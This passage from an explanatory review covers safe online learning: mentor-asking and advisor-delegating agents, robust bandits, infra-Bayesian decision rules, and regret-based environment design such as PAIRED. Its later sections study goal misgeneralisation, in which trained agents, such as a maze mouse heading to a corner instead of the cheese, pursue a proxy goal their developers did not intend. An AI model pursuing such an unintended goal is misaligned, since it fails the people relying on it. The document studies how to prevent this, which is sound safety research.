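2. It draws an action with Exp3 and explores with a probability of at least C/(zτ), or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Since it does not know C in advance, it relies on an estimate of this probability that must never be too low.
3. It also explores at least a small share γ of the time, whatever the estimate. After each exploration step, it divides the surrogate payoff by the probability of exploring and passes the result to Exp3.

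Limiting the penalty does not hide any risk the agent actually takes. When C/τ is above z, the agent always explores, so it never deploys the action. When C/τ is below z, the surrogate equals the true net payoff.

Exploration becomes rare because Exp3 learns to avoid the actions that require it. The model assumes that some action is never risky. That action's total surrogate payoff cannot be negative, and Exp3 does nearly as well. The agent's total penalty therefore cannot be much larger than its total ordinary payoff, which is at most T. The required exploration probabilities are the penalties divided by z, so their sum is at most about T/z. The sum of the estimates exceeds theirs by at most a constant factor.

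With z = T^(1/6) and γ = T^(−1/6), both regret and the number of exploration steps are of order T^(5/6) with high probability, however small τ is. But the constants are large. An agent that explores in every round earns nothing and has a regret of at most T. With ten actions, the proven bound improves on T only if the game lasts more than six million rounds.

The agent's protection depends on the estimate of risk. Suppose the game lasts a million rounds, so γ is 0.1, and an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe has an estimated risk of zero. The first time the agent draws this action, it deploys it with probability 0.9.

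Without a safe action, accurate estimates still keep the agent from deploying anything too risky, but it may have to explore in every round and never do anything useful. Standing still is a safe action for many machines, but not for a self-driving car on a motorway. The model also requires someone to measure an action's risk without letting the agent take it, perhaps with a simulation or a human reviewer.

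### Asking a mentor

An agent may not need estimates of risk if it can ask what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study an agent that sees an input in each round, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, it sees which action the mentor chooses, and that action takes effect.

The payoff in a round is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole game without one is the product of these payoffs. An agent whose payoff is 0.9999 in every round is only 0.0001 per round short of perfect, which would normally count as excellent. But over 10,000 rounds, it has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe.

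Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as

ln(product of the mentor's payoffs) − ln(product of the agent's payoffs),

and require the total to approach zero as T grows. The agent must also ask in a shrinking share of rounds. It never observes a payoff, because in practice one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to similar inputs. If a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise the same probably is too. The formal assumption is that copying the mentor's action from an input at distance d changes the payoff by at most L × d, for some constant L.

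This is not enough in general. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and there are two actions. An opponent divides the range into 10,000 sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which action is perfectly safe there. With L = 1, the other action can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 100 questions learns about at most 1% of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Over a million rounds, it makes about 495,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about four in a million, whereas the mentor would have been safe throughout.

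The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too complex. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the opponent is smooth. These are also the conditions under which an agent can learn when no catastrophe is possible.

1. The agent runs Hedge over the policies and updates it with the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. This keeps the number of disagreements with the mentor small.
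2. Before it takes the action that Hedge recommends, it looks for a similar input on which the mentor chose that action. If there is none within a distance r, it asks.

A mistake can then do at most about Lr of harm, because the mentor took the same action on a similar input. Without the distance check, Hedge would still make few mistakes, but any one of them could be fatal. The check doesn't limit how often the agent makes mistakes, so the agent also needs Hedge.

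### Mentors in a world without resets

Regret in this model compares the agent with the mentor only on the inputs the agent faced, even if the mentor's actions would have led to better inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a Markov decision process with infinitely many states and no resets. Regret is now the mentor's expected total payoff minus the agent's when the two start from the same state and act separately. An agent that enters a trap in round 1 therefore has regret in every later round if the mentor avoids the trap.

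The proof reuses the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe. If the agent's mistakes together change the chance of being in any given set of states by at most 0.01, compared with following the mentor, then this difference loses the agent at most 0.01 points per round on average, or 0.01 × T over T rounds. The proof therefore multiplies the total regret from the catastrophe model by T. If that regret shrinks towards zero as T grows, the regret here grows more slowly than T, but sublinear regret in the catastrophe model would not be enough to show this.

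The rates that Plaut and colleagues proved for the method depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table gives these rates for 100 million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of rounds in which the agent asks | Mistakes | Cost of each mistake | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
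| 10 | 43% | 2.3 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks a question in nearly half of all rounds, and the guarantee is still weak. Covering the space of possible states takes more questions as the number of dimensions grows. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that initial data could reduce the number of questions.

The agent in Kosoy's two worlds would be safe. In round 1 it has no earlier answers to rely on, so it asks the mentor, sees the mentor choose the harmless action, and copies that choice from then on.

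This safety comes from the mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's faults. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, an agent with zero regret still has a 63% chance of causing one over 10,000 rounds. In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if they cannot find one.

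A good mentor also can't help if the agent doesn't realise it should ask. Suppose the agent's measure of distance ignores the density of a spot on an X-ray. A dangerous spot may then look identical to a harmless one that the mentor has already dismissed, so the agent doesn't ask, and the limit on the harm from a mistake no longer holds. The theorem requires the agent to measure the relevant distances perfectly, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem in machine learning.

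### Delegating to an advisor

An agent that imitates a mentor has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor. In Kosoy's model, however, an agent can learn to act almost optimally with the help of a mediocre but safe advisor. The agent may delegate any action to the advisor, and it then observes what the advisor did and which state followed. The environment never resets and has finitely many states and actions.

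In every state, the advisor must never take an action that reduces the best long-run payoff still available, and it must take an optimal action with probability greater than ε. It could therefore choose at random among the safe actions if ε is small enough.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes both the transitions and the advisor's behaviour. The agent then repeats these steps.

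1. It draws a hypothesis with the probability it currently assigns to it, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, it delegates.
4. It updates its probabilities after every round and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

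The agent learns something from delegating, whatever the advisor does. If the advisor takes the action in question, the agent can rule out every hypothesis under which that action was unsafe. If the advisor repeatedly avoids it, the agent gradually loses confidence in the hypothesis that recommended it, because the advisor should take an optimal action at least sometimes.

Kosoy discounts later payoffs by a factor γ per round, so the agent effectively plans over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Regret grows as the ¾ power of this horizon, and the number of delegations grows as its fourth root. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million rounds gives a regret of one million and only 100 delegations.

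The regret bound has large constants. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 10 actions, ε is 0.1, and ordinary errors are easy to correct. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound is informative only for horizons longer than about 92 million rounds. With 20 hypotheses, the horizon must be more than 80 times as long. The agent also has to update a probability for every hypothesis, which limits the method to simple worlds.

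Even with a perfect advisor, the agent may discard the true hypothesis after a run of misleading evidence and then wrongly consider a dangerous action safe. The probability of this is at most Nη, so lowering the threshold η makes the agent safer but requires more delegations.

An advisor who takes risks can mislead the agent more seriously. Suppose the advisor takes an action that leads to a trap half the time, and happens to avoid the trap. Under every hypothesis the agent considers, the advisor takes only safe actions, so the agent now rules out every hypothesis on which this action is dangerous. From then on, the agent takes the action whenever doing so looks profitable, without asking the advisor, even though asking was supposed to keep it out of traps.

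## Regret measured against a guaranteed payoff

Kosoy's delegating agent needs one of its hypotheses to describe the world exactly, including how the advisor behaves. With Alexander Appel and others, she has since developed an approach in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. The agent assumes that an opponent controls the unspecified part, and measures its regret against the payoff it could have guaranteed whatever the opponent did.

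### Credal sets

Here, a hypothesis about a bandit problem gives each action a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, instead of the usual single distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies the resulting game, which later papers call *robust bandits*.

1. Before the first round, the opponent picks the true hypothesis from a class that the agent knows. The agent does not learn which one it is.
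2. In each round, the agent picks an action.
3. The opponent picks any distribution from that action's credal set. Its choice may depend on the whole history and on the action just taken.
4. The agent sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a payoff, which depends in a known way on the action and the outcome.

An action's guaranteed payoff is its lowest expected payoff over all the distributions in its credal set. Let V* be the highest guaranteed payoff of any action under the true hypothesis, which makes it the maximin value. Regret is then

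T × V* − (the agent's expected total payoff).

Suppose action A's expected payoff can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and action B's anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. A guarantees 0.4 and B guarantees 0.5, so V* is 0.5 and an agent that always plays B has no regret by this measure. But the opponent might set A to 0.9 and B to 0.5 in every round. Regret in hindsight, the measure used so far, would then be 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds.

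The new measure is more lenient, and it still works against an opponent who sees the agent's draw before setting the payoffs, because V* counts only what an action can guarantee against such an opponent. In the earlier example, the seller always predicts which box the buyer will take. If the true hypothesis allows a box to hold anything from nothing to $3, the worst outcome of buying is a $1 loss, while walking away always yields $0. V* is therefore $0, and a buyer who walks away has no regret under this measure, compared with $2 a day when regret is measured in hindsight.

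With only a few actions, the agent can use an existing algorithm, Exp3. The opponent's strategy specifies a reply to each possible action, and the agent can treat these replies as the round's payoffs. Exp3 then earns nearly as much as any fixed action, including the one that guarantees V*. In the example with A and B, an agent that uses Exp3 without knowing the intervals can expect at least 4,833 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with a guaranteed 5,000. When there are too many actions to try each one, the agent needs new methods.

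### The grain-of-truth problem

Many guarantees for learning agents assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is hard to satisfy when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Each wants low regret against every strategy in that class. But a strategy that achieves this may have to be more complex than any member of the class, and so lie outside it. At least one player then faces an opponent whose strategy is outside the class they assumed. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a general and natural class that includes strategies with low regret against every member. It remains open, despite some progress with reflective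 oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

One alternative is an *agnostic* guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the agent with the best strategy in a class. Hedge has such a guarantee, but similar results are hard to get beyond simple settings. With bandit feedback, the bound grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so a class a million times larger makes the bound a thousand times larger. For agents whose actions change their situation, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites problems in which regret in hindsight is exponential in the length of an episode. Measuring regret against V* avoids this impossibility result.

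Credal sets keep the assumption that one hypothesis is true but make it easier to satisfy. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot can use ordinary probabilities for how objects move. It needs a set of distributions only for the people around it, who may react to its earlier behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy illustrates the approach with a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. An ordinary bandit model with fixed probabilities would ignore changes in this split. Exp3 cannot handle an unlimited number of possible timings, and drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light stays red slightly longer. In this example, a hypothesis fixes only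 the expected total number of beach and cinema trips.

Kosoy's algorithm relies on optimism about which hypothesis is true.

1. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, the agent picks the one with the highest guaranteed payoff.
2. It plays the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome lets it narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
3. It discards the hypotheses that the average contradicts and starts again.

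As long as the true hypothesis is still in the running, the one the agent picks guarantees at least V*. If the outcomes are consistent with the agent's choice, the agent earns about that much or more. If they are not, it learns something, and a geometric argument limits how often this can happen. The result is regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, under four conditions:

- each credal set restricts only the expected outcome
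- these restrictions are linear equations
- the payoff is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply
- the hypotheses correspond to points in a bounded, finite-dimensional set, and the equations depend linearly on these points

The example with A and B does not meet the second condition, because its intervals are inequalities. Kosoy mentions, without giving the argument, that hypotheses which only limit the mean payoff often lead to poor regret bounds.

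The bound also depends on the angle at which the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. If they only graze its edge, a small error in estimating them can greatly change which outcomes seem possible. Examples in Kosoy's thesis show that bounds of this kind cannot avoid this dependence.

The factor multiplying √T can be large even in a small problem. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month to treat three symptoms, one of which nobody can predict. Ignoring logarithms and other constants, the regret bound after T months is about 4,600√T. If monthly payoffs differ by at most 2 points, regret can't exceed 2T, so the bound is uninformative for the first five million months.

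### Decision-estimation bounds

Appel and Kosoy ask which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at all. They extend the *decision-estimation coefficient*, a measure that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary hypotheses. The agent keeps an estimate of how outcomes depend on its actions and then chooses a mixture p. One version of the coefficient is

min over p of max over h of [V(h) − (payoff of p under the estimate) − γ × (distance from the estimate to h)],

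where V(h) is the best guaranteed payoff under hypothesis h, and the payoff and distance are averages over the agent's draw from p. The first two terms are the agent's regret if h is true and the estimate predicts its payoff correctly. The third rewards the agent for actions that would show whether h is false, and γ sets the value of this information. The distance is zero if the estimated distribution lies in h's credal set, because an opponent bound by h could have produced it.

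In the version of the coefficient used for the theorem, ε sets how close a hypothesis must be to the estimate to count as hard to distinguish from it. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can keep its estimation errors low enough, its regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no agent can achieve this. The theory is less precise about the exact rate. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the best possible regret is between about T^(1/2) and T^(3/4), ignoring the difficulty of estimation.

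Appel and Kosoy make the estimate with a betting market inspired partly by *Garrabrant induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues devised for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. In Garrabrant induction, traders bet on the statements, and prices are set so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In Appel and Kosoy's market, the bettors represent hypotheses about the environment.

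1. The market sets odds on the outcomes of each action so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.
2. Each bettor bets against the odds if they lie outside its hypothesis's credal set.
3. The outcome redistributes the wealth, which changes the next odds.

A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits on average whenever the odds lie outside that hypothesis's credal set. Its share of the wealth cannot exceed 100%, so the odds cannot stay far outside the set for long. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error is at most about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds the agent plays.

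The market also needs a pessimistic bettor. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees that an action's average payoff is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A market that always predicts 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but makes the agent too optimistic. The pessimistic bettor profits from such overestimates until the odds correct them.

For Kosoy's linear problems, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. That would make the bound for the patient about ten times smaller. Appel and Kosoy also achieve order √T in Markov decision processes whose transitions have credal sets, where the best earlier result was T^(2/3). But their bound grows faster with the number of states than the earlier one. For ten states and two actions, it becomes the smaller of the two only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms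 and with payoffs on the same scale. They don't show how to run the algorithm efficiently in either setting.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published the first efficient algorithm for a class of linear robust bandits. In this class, actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the payoff is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the expected outcome, and the solution set must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

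The first, simpler algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3). The agent plays in blocks of n rounds and keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has evidence for.

1. If there is an action for which the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome, the agent plays it for a block.
2. Otherwise, it plays the action with the highest guaranteed payoff, assuming that the opponent can produce only outcomes in the ellipsoid.
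3. If the average outcome of the block lies outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The agent is optimistic because it assumes the opponent can do only what the evidence so far suggests. If a block brings no surprise, the agent has earned nearly V* per round, with a random error of about 1/√n. A surprise may waste the whole block, but each one at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's volume, so the number of surprises grows only with log n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret is therefore of order n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3).

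For an easy case with two-dimensional actions and outcomes, the explicit bound for this algorithm becomes informative only after more than a billion rounds.

The faster algorithm checks the average after every outcome and ends the block as soon as there is enough evidence of a surprise. When choosing an action, it also considers outcomes outside the ellipsoid, but adds a penalty to their payoffs that grows with λ and with their distance from the ellipsoid. A block of length n then has regret of about λ + n/λ. There are only about log T blocks, so the total is about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T gives regret of order √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

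To choose an action, the agent maximises a payoff that the opponent minimises. Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a single maximisation problem with a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints, which a known algorithm solves in polynomial time. They report that GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T after they gave it their notes.

### Where learning becomes intractable

Small changes to the setting make efficient learning impossible under standard assumptions in complexity theory. This happens in each of the following cases:

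- the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, as they do when they represent probabilities over a finite list
- the actions form a polytope, such as a cube
- the equations multiply the coordinates of the action by those of the outcome

For example, suppose the actions form a cube, with each action assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every point in a network. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which the guaranteed payoff rises with the sum of the squared differences between linked points. The best action gives every point either −1 or 1, and so divides the network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. Finding this division is NP-hard, so even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot find the best action efficiently. An efficient learner with low regret could be used to solve the same problem.

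Learning can also be hard when the best action for a known hypothesis is easy to find. In another construction, the true hypothesis is a hidden group of k people who all know each other, and the agent has to name k people. An agent that knows the hypothesis can name the group. But in every round the opponent can show the agent the complete list of who knows whom, which is consistent with every such group. To keep regret low, the agent must find such a group on its own, which is another NP-hard problem.

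The efficient algorithm does not apply to the traffic lights or the patient, because the sets of outcomes in those cases are not balls. These hardness results concern problems of growing size, so they do not rule out fast solutions to small problems.

### Pessimism and hopeless cases

An agent that prepares for the worst may seem unable to do anything useful, since a meteor could always make its efforts worthless. *Infra-Bayesianism*, the broader theory that Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, has an answer to this. An infra-Bayesian agent can assign ordinary probabilities to hypotheses and assume the worst only within each one. It scores an action by

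Σ over h of (probability of h) × (the action's guaranteed payoff under h).

Suppose an agent can either work or say goodbye to its friends. It is 95% confident in a hypothesis under which working has a payoff of 0.9 and saying goodbye has a payoff of 0.1. Under the other hypothesis, anything can happen, including a meteor that reduces every payoff to 0. Both actions then have a guaranteed payoff of 0, so this hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, and the agent works. The agent would also work if the second hypothesis guaranteed every action the same high payoff.

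Even if goodbyes are still worth 0.05 when the meteor strikes, work scores higher, at 0.855 against 0.0975 for goodbyes. The objection holds, however, if the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to the two hypotheses and has to treat them as a single credal set. Work then guarantees 0 and goodbyes guarantee 0.05, so the agent spends its time saying goodbye.

Learning can also make the agent less pessimistic. Several hypotheses may be true at once, and an agent with low regret under all of them must earn nearly the highest payoff that any of them guarantees. In the example with A and B, suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that A always pays at least 0.8 on average. If that is true, the agent must learn to earn about 0.8 per round. Without such a hypothesis, it can play B forever and have no regret, even if A pays 0.9 every time. If the only true hypothesis is that anything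 can happen, V* is the payoff that an action secures in the worst case, so low regret may guarantee almost no payoff.

A Bayesian discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what it would have earned in them, because this affects which distribution is worst overall. The agent therefore still wants to follow its original plan after seeing the data. This way of learning does not remove Lim and Park's worry that such a plan can look unreasonable at that point.

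### Experiments with two actions

The workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems without states. The researchers tested it on Newcomb's problem and on bandits with two actions. When they gave it a single ordinary prior, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

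In one test, action 1 paid between 0.3 and 0.7 on average and action 2 paid between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always played action 2, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. In the worst case, it earned 0.3 per round less than the better action would have, while a Bayesian agent that always played action 1 earned 0.5 less. This comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent because the Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme case. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose action 2.

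According to the paper, the agent is right to stay with action 2 even if action 1 keeps paying more, because an adversary might be setting a trap. But in a long game, Exp3 offers nearly the same protection while still letting the agent benefit from action 1's higher payoffs. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent using Exp3 has an expected payoff of at least 0.38 per round against any opponent within these limits, and at least 0.68 if action 1 always pays 0.7.

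Caution is more useful when a single mistake can cause a very large loss. In another test, one action had an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the action with the higher average reward also had a small chance of a catastrophe that lost 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The reported figures imply games of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent chose the dangerous action.

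| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian who knew this, and far better than one who was badly wrong about it. When nearly all worlds were safe, it typically played the worse action in 99 of the 100 rounds. Taking the medians as typical, it does better than the overconfident Bayesian once more than about 6% of worlds are risky. Someone who knows the share is below that has good reason to call the agent too pessimistic.

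## Training agents to have low regret

The agents in the earlier sections follow written rules, and their guarantees are proved from those rules. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which acquire their behaviour in training, so nobody can prove a regret bound from their design alone. Researchers can still use regret to decide what a network trains on. An opponent can pick the simulated worlds in which an agent's regret is highest. For language models, the training data can include opponents that the model would otherwise fail to predict.

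### An opponent that designs the environment

Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot in simulation to pick objects out of a bin. Nobody can list every arrangement of objects that the robot will meet. In *unsupervised environment design*, the developers specify only what can vary, such as the positions of the objects, and a program called the designer chooses the values during training. Each fully specified environment is called a level.

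*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches each of three kinds of environment designer with a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown.

| How the designer picks levels | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|
| At random | Treat all levels as equally likely |
| Where the agent earns least | Maximin |
| Where the agent's regret is largest | Minimax regret |

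As in Savage's one-shot rule, regret in a level compares the agent with the best policy for that level.

A designer that minimises the agent's payoff can simply wall off the goal of a maze. The agent then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. A designer that maximises regret has no reason to build such a maze, because even the best policy would earn nothing there, so the agent's regret is zero.

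### PAIRED

The designer cannot compute regret directly because nobody knows the best policy for each new level. PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues, trains a second learner (the antagonist) to estimate what the agent could have achieved.

1. The designer builds a level.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The antagonist's best payoff minus the agent's average payoff serves as the estimate of regret.
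4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the designer and the antagonist to raise this number, and the agent to lower it.

If faster solutions get more reward, the antagonist gets the most reward in easy levels. The designer then maximises regret by choosing the easiest level that the agent still fails, and has to find harder levels as the agent improves.

If we treat the designer and the antagonist as one player who gains exactly what the agent loses, training is a two-player zero-sum game. By the minimax theorem, the agent's policy at an equilibrium has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

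The proof requires that the designer and the antagonist cannot gain even by changing their behaviour together. Suppose there are two levels, both learners can solve only level 1, and the designer always picks it. If the designer alone switches to level 2, both learners fail and the estimated regret is still zero. If the antagonist alone learns to solve level 2, it gains nothing, because the designer never picks that level. Nobody gains by changing alone, yet the agent has high regret in level 2. Without this requirement, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs badly. Training may also fail to reach any equilibrium.

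Minimax regret has another advantage when every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. Suppose the payoffs for success differ from one another by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and so do the payoffs for failure. If some policy succeeds in every solvable level, then every minimax-regret policy does too, because the successful policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails a solvable level has regret of at least the gap. Maximin doesn't guarantee this. It ranks a policy that earns 0 in two levels above one that earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second.

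This result fails if the agent may randomise between policies. Suppose policy A earns 75 in each of five levels, and five other policies each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, a different one each time. A has a regret of 25 in every level, and each of the others has a regret of 100 in the level where it earns 0. But an agent that picks one of the other five at random has an expected payoff of 80 in every level. Its worst expected regret is 20, so it is preferred to A under minimax regret, although it fails a fifth of the time. Dennis and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximising the average payoff can also favour a policy that sometimes fails.

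In the experiments, agents learned to cross small mazes that they could only partly see, and then attempted mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents solved one of these, the Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents trained with a payoff-minimising designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. These percentages are rough, since there were only 50 trials per maze. In another test, the designer could push against the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once there was no limit on how hard it could push, the payoff-minimising designer drove the robot's payoff to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's designer kept the task possible.

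### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new situation even though it keeps its skill, because it uses that skill for a goal that its developers did not intend. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Its developers will hardly notice until the cheese is somewhere else and the mouse still navigates the maze to the top-left corner.

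*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls the unintended goal a proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best payoff for the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share once the agent is in use. The dangerous case is when α is small and β is large.

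Training never finds exactly the best policy, so the theorems cover policies within some distance ε of the optimum. They assume payoffs between 0 and 1.

- **Average payoff.** If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the highest average payoff in training pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, and falls more than βC short of the best payoff for the true goal.
- **Worst-case regret.** Every policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best payoff in use, whatever mixture of levels it meets.

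If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner scores at most 0.01 below the optimum on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore not correct this behaviour. A designer that chooses mazes to maximise the mouse's regret would move the cheese away from the corner.

The second theorem has a short proof. Because the agent can see the level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, and hence in any mixture of levels. But the theorem assumes much more successful training than the first does, because coming within 0.01 of the optimum is far harder in every level than on average. The first theorem shows only that a misdirected policy can be among the nearly optimal ones,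 not that training will find it.

In practice, the designer must also be able to produce the distinguishing levels, and the payoffs in those levels must reflect the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that developers may specify payoffs wrongly in these unusual cases. If they do, extra training on them would reinforce the mistake.

### Three experiments with a mouse

The same researchers tested the idea in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

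| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that random training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys too | About 10% |

In the last game, opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting more than it can use.

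The researchers compared random training with two regret-based methods. One generates random levels and stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret for the agent to practise on. The other, ACCEL, also adds slightly altered copies of stored levels. The researchers tried two ways of estimating regret for these methods. The practical one subtracts the agent's current payoff from the highest payoff it has ever achieved in the level, and the ideal one subtracts it from the exact best possible payoff.

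With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods still worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share that random training needed. ACCEL with exact regret was very robust in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. Achieving this improvement took roughly twice the computing time. Training at random for longer was less effective. In the dish game, random training with 1.5 billion steps was less robust than most regret-based methods with 200 million.

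The regret-based methods also failed in some cases. When the share of distinguishing levels was too low, all but the best combination pursued the proxy goal, because the designer rarely or never found a level that would expose the mistake. The threshold varied with the method. When α was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its alterations could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese. Even well-trained mice failed to fetch the cheese at some positions in a maze.

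The worst failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random training. When a level has only three chests, an agent rarely opens many of them by chance, so its highest payoff so far was well below the best possible payoff. The estimate therefore made it look as if the agent had little left to learn from these levels.

In the corner game, agents trained on levels from designers that minimised the agent's payoff did not learn to handle even ordinary levels. For most values of α, about 80% of the levels these designers stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels.

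The dish game also shows that the danger depends on the network as well as the levels. The researchers made the dish conspicuous by encoding its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. When they encoded each position once, even random training with few distinguishing levels produced a fairly robust agent.

### Errors in the estimate of regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the designer picks levels whose regret is up to δ below the maximum, the agent in use may fall ε + δ short of the best payoff. If each estimate of regret can be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the designer may overrate one level by 0.2 and underrate the level with the highest regret by 0.2, so δ can be 0.4. If the estimate is zero in a level where the agent earns nothing and could have earned 1, δ can be 1 and the guarantee is empty.

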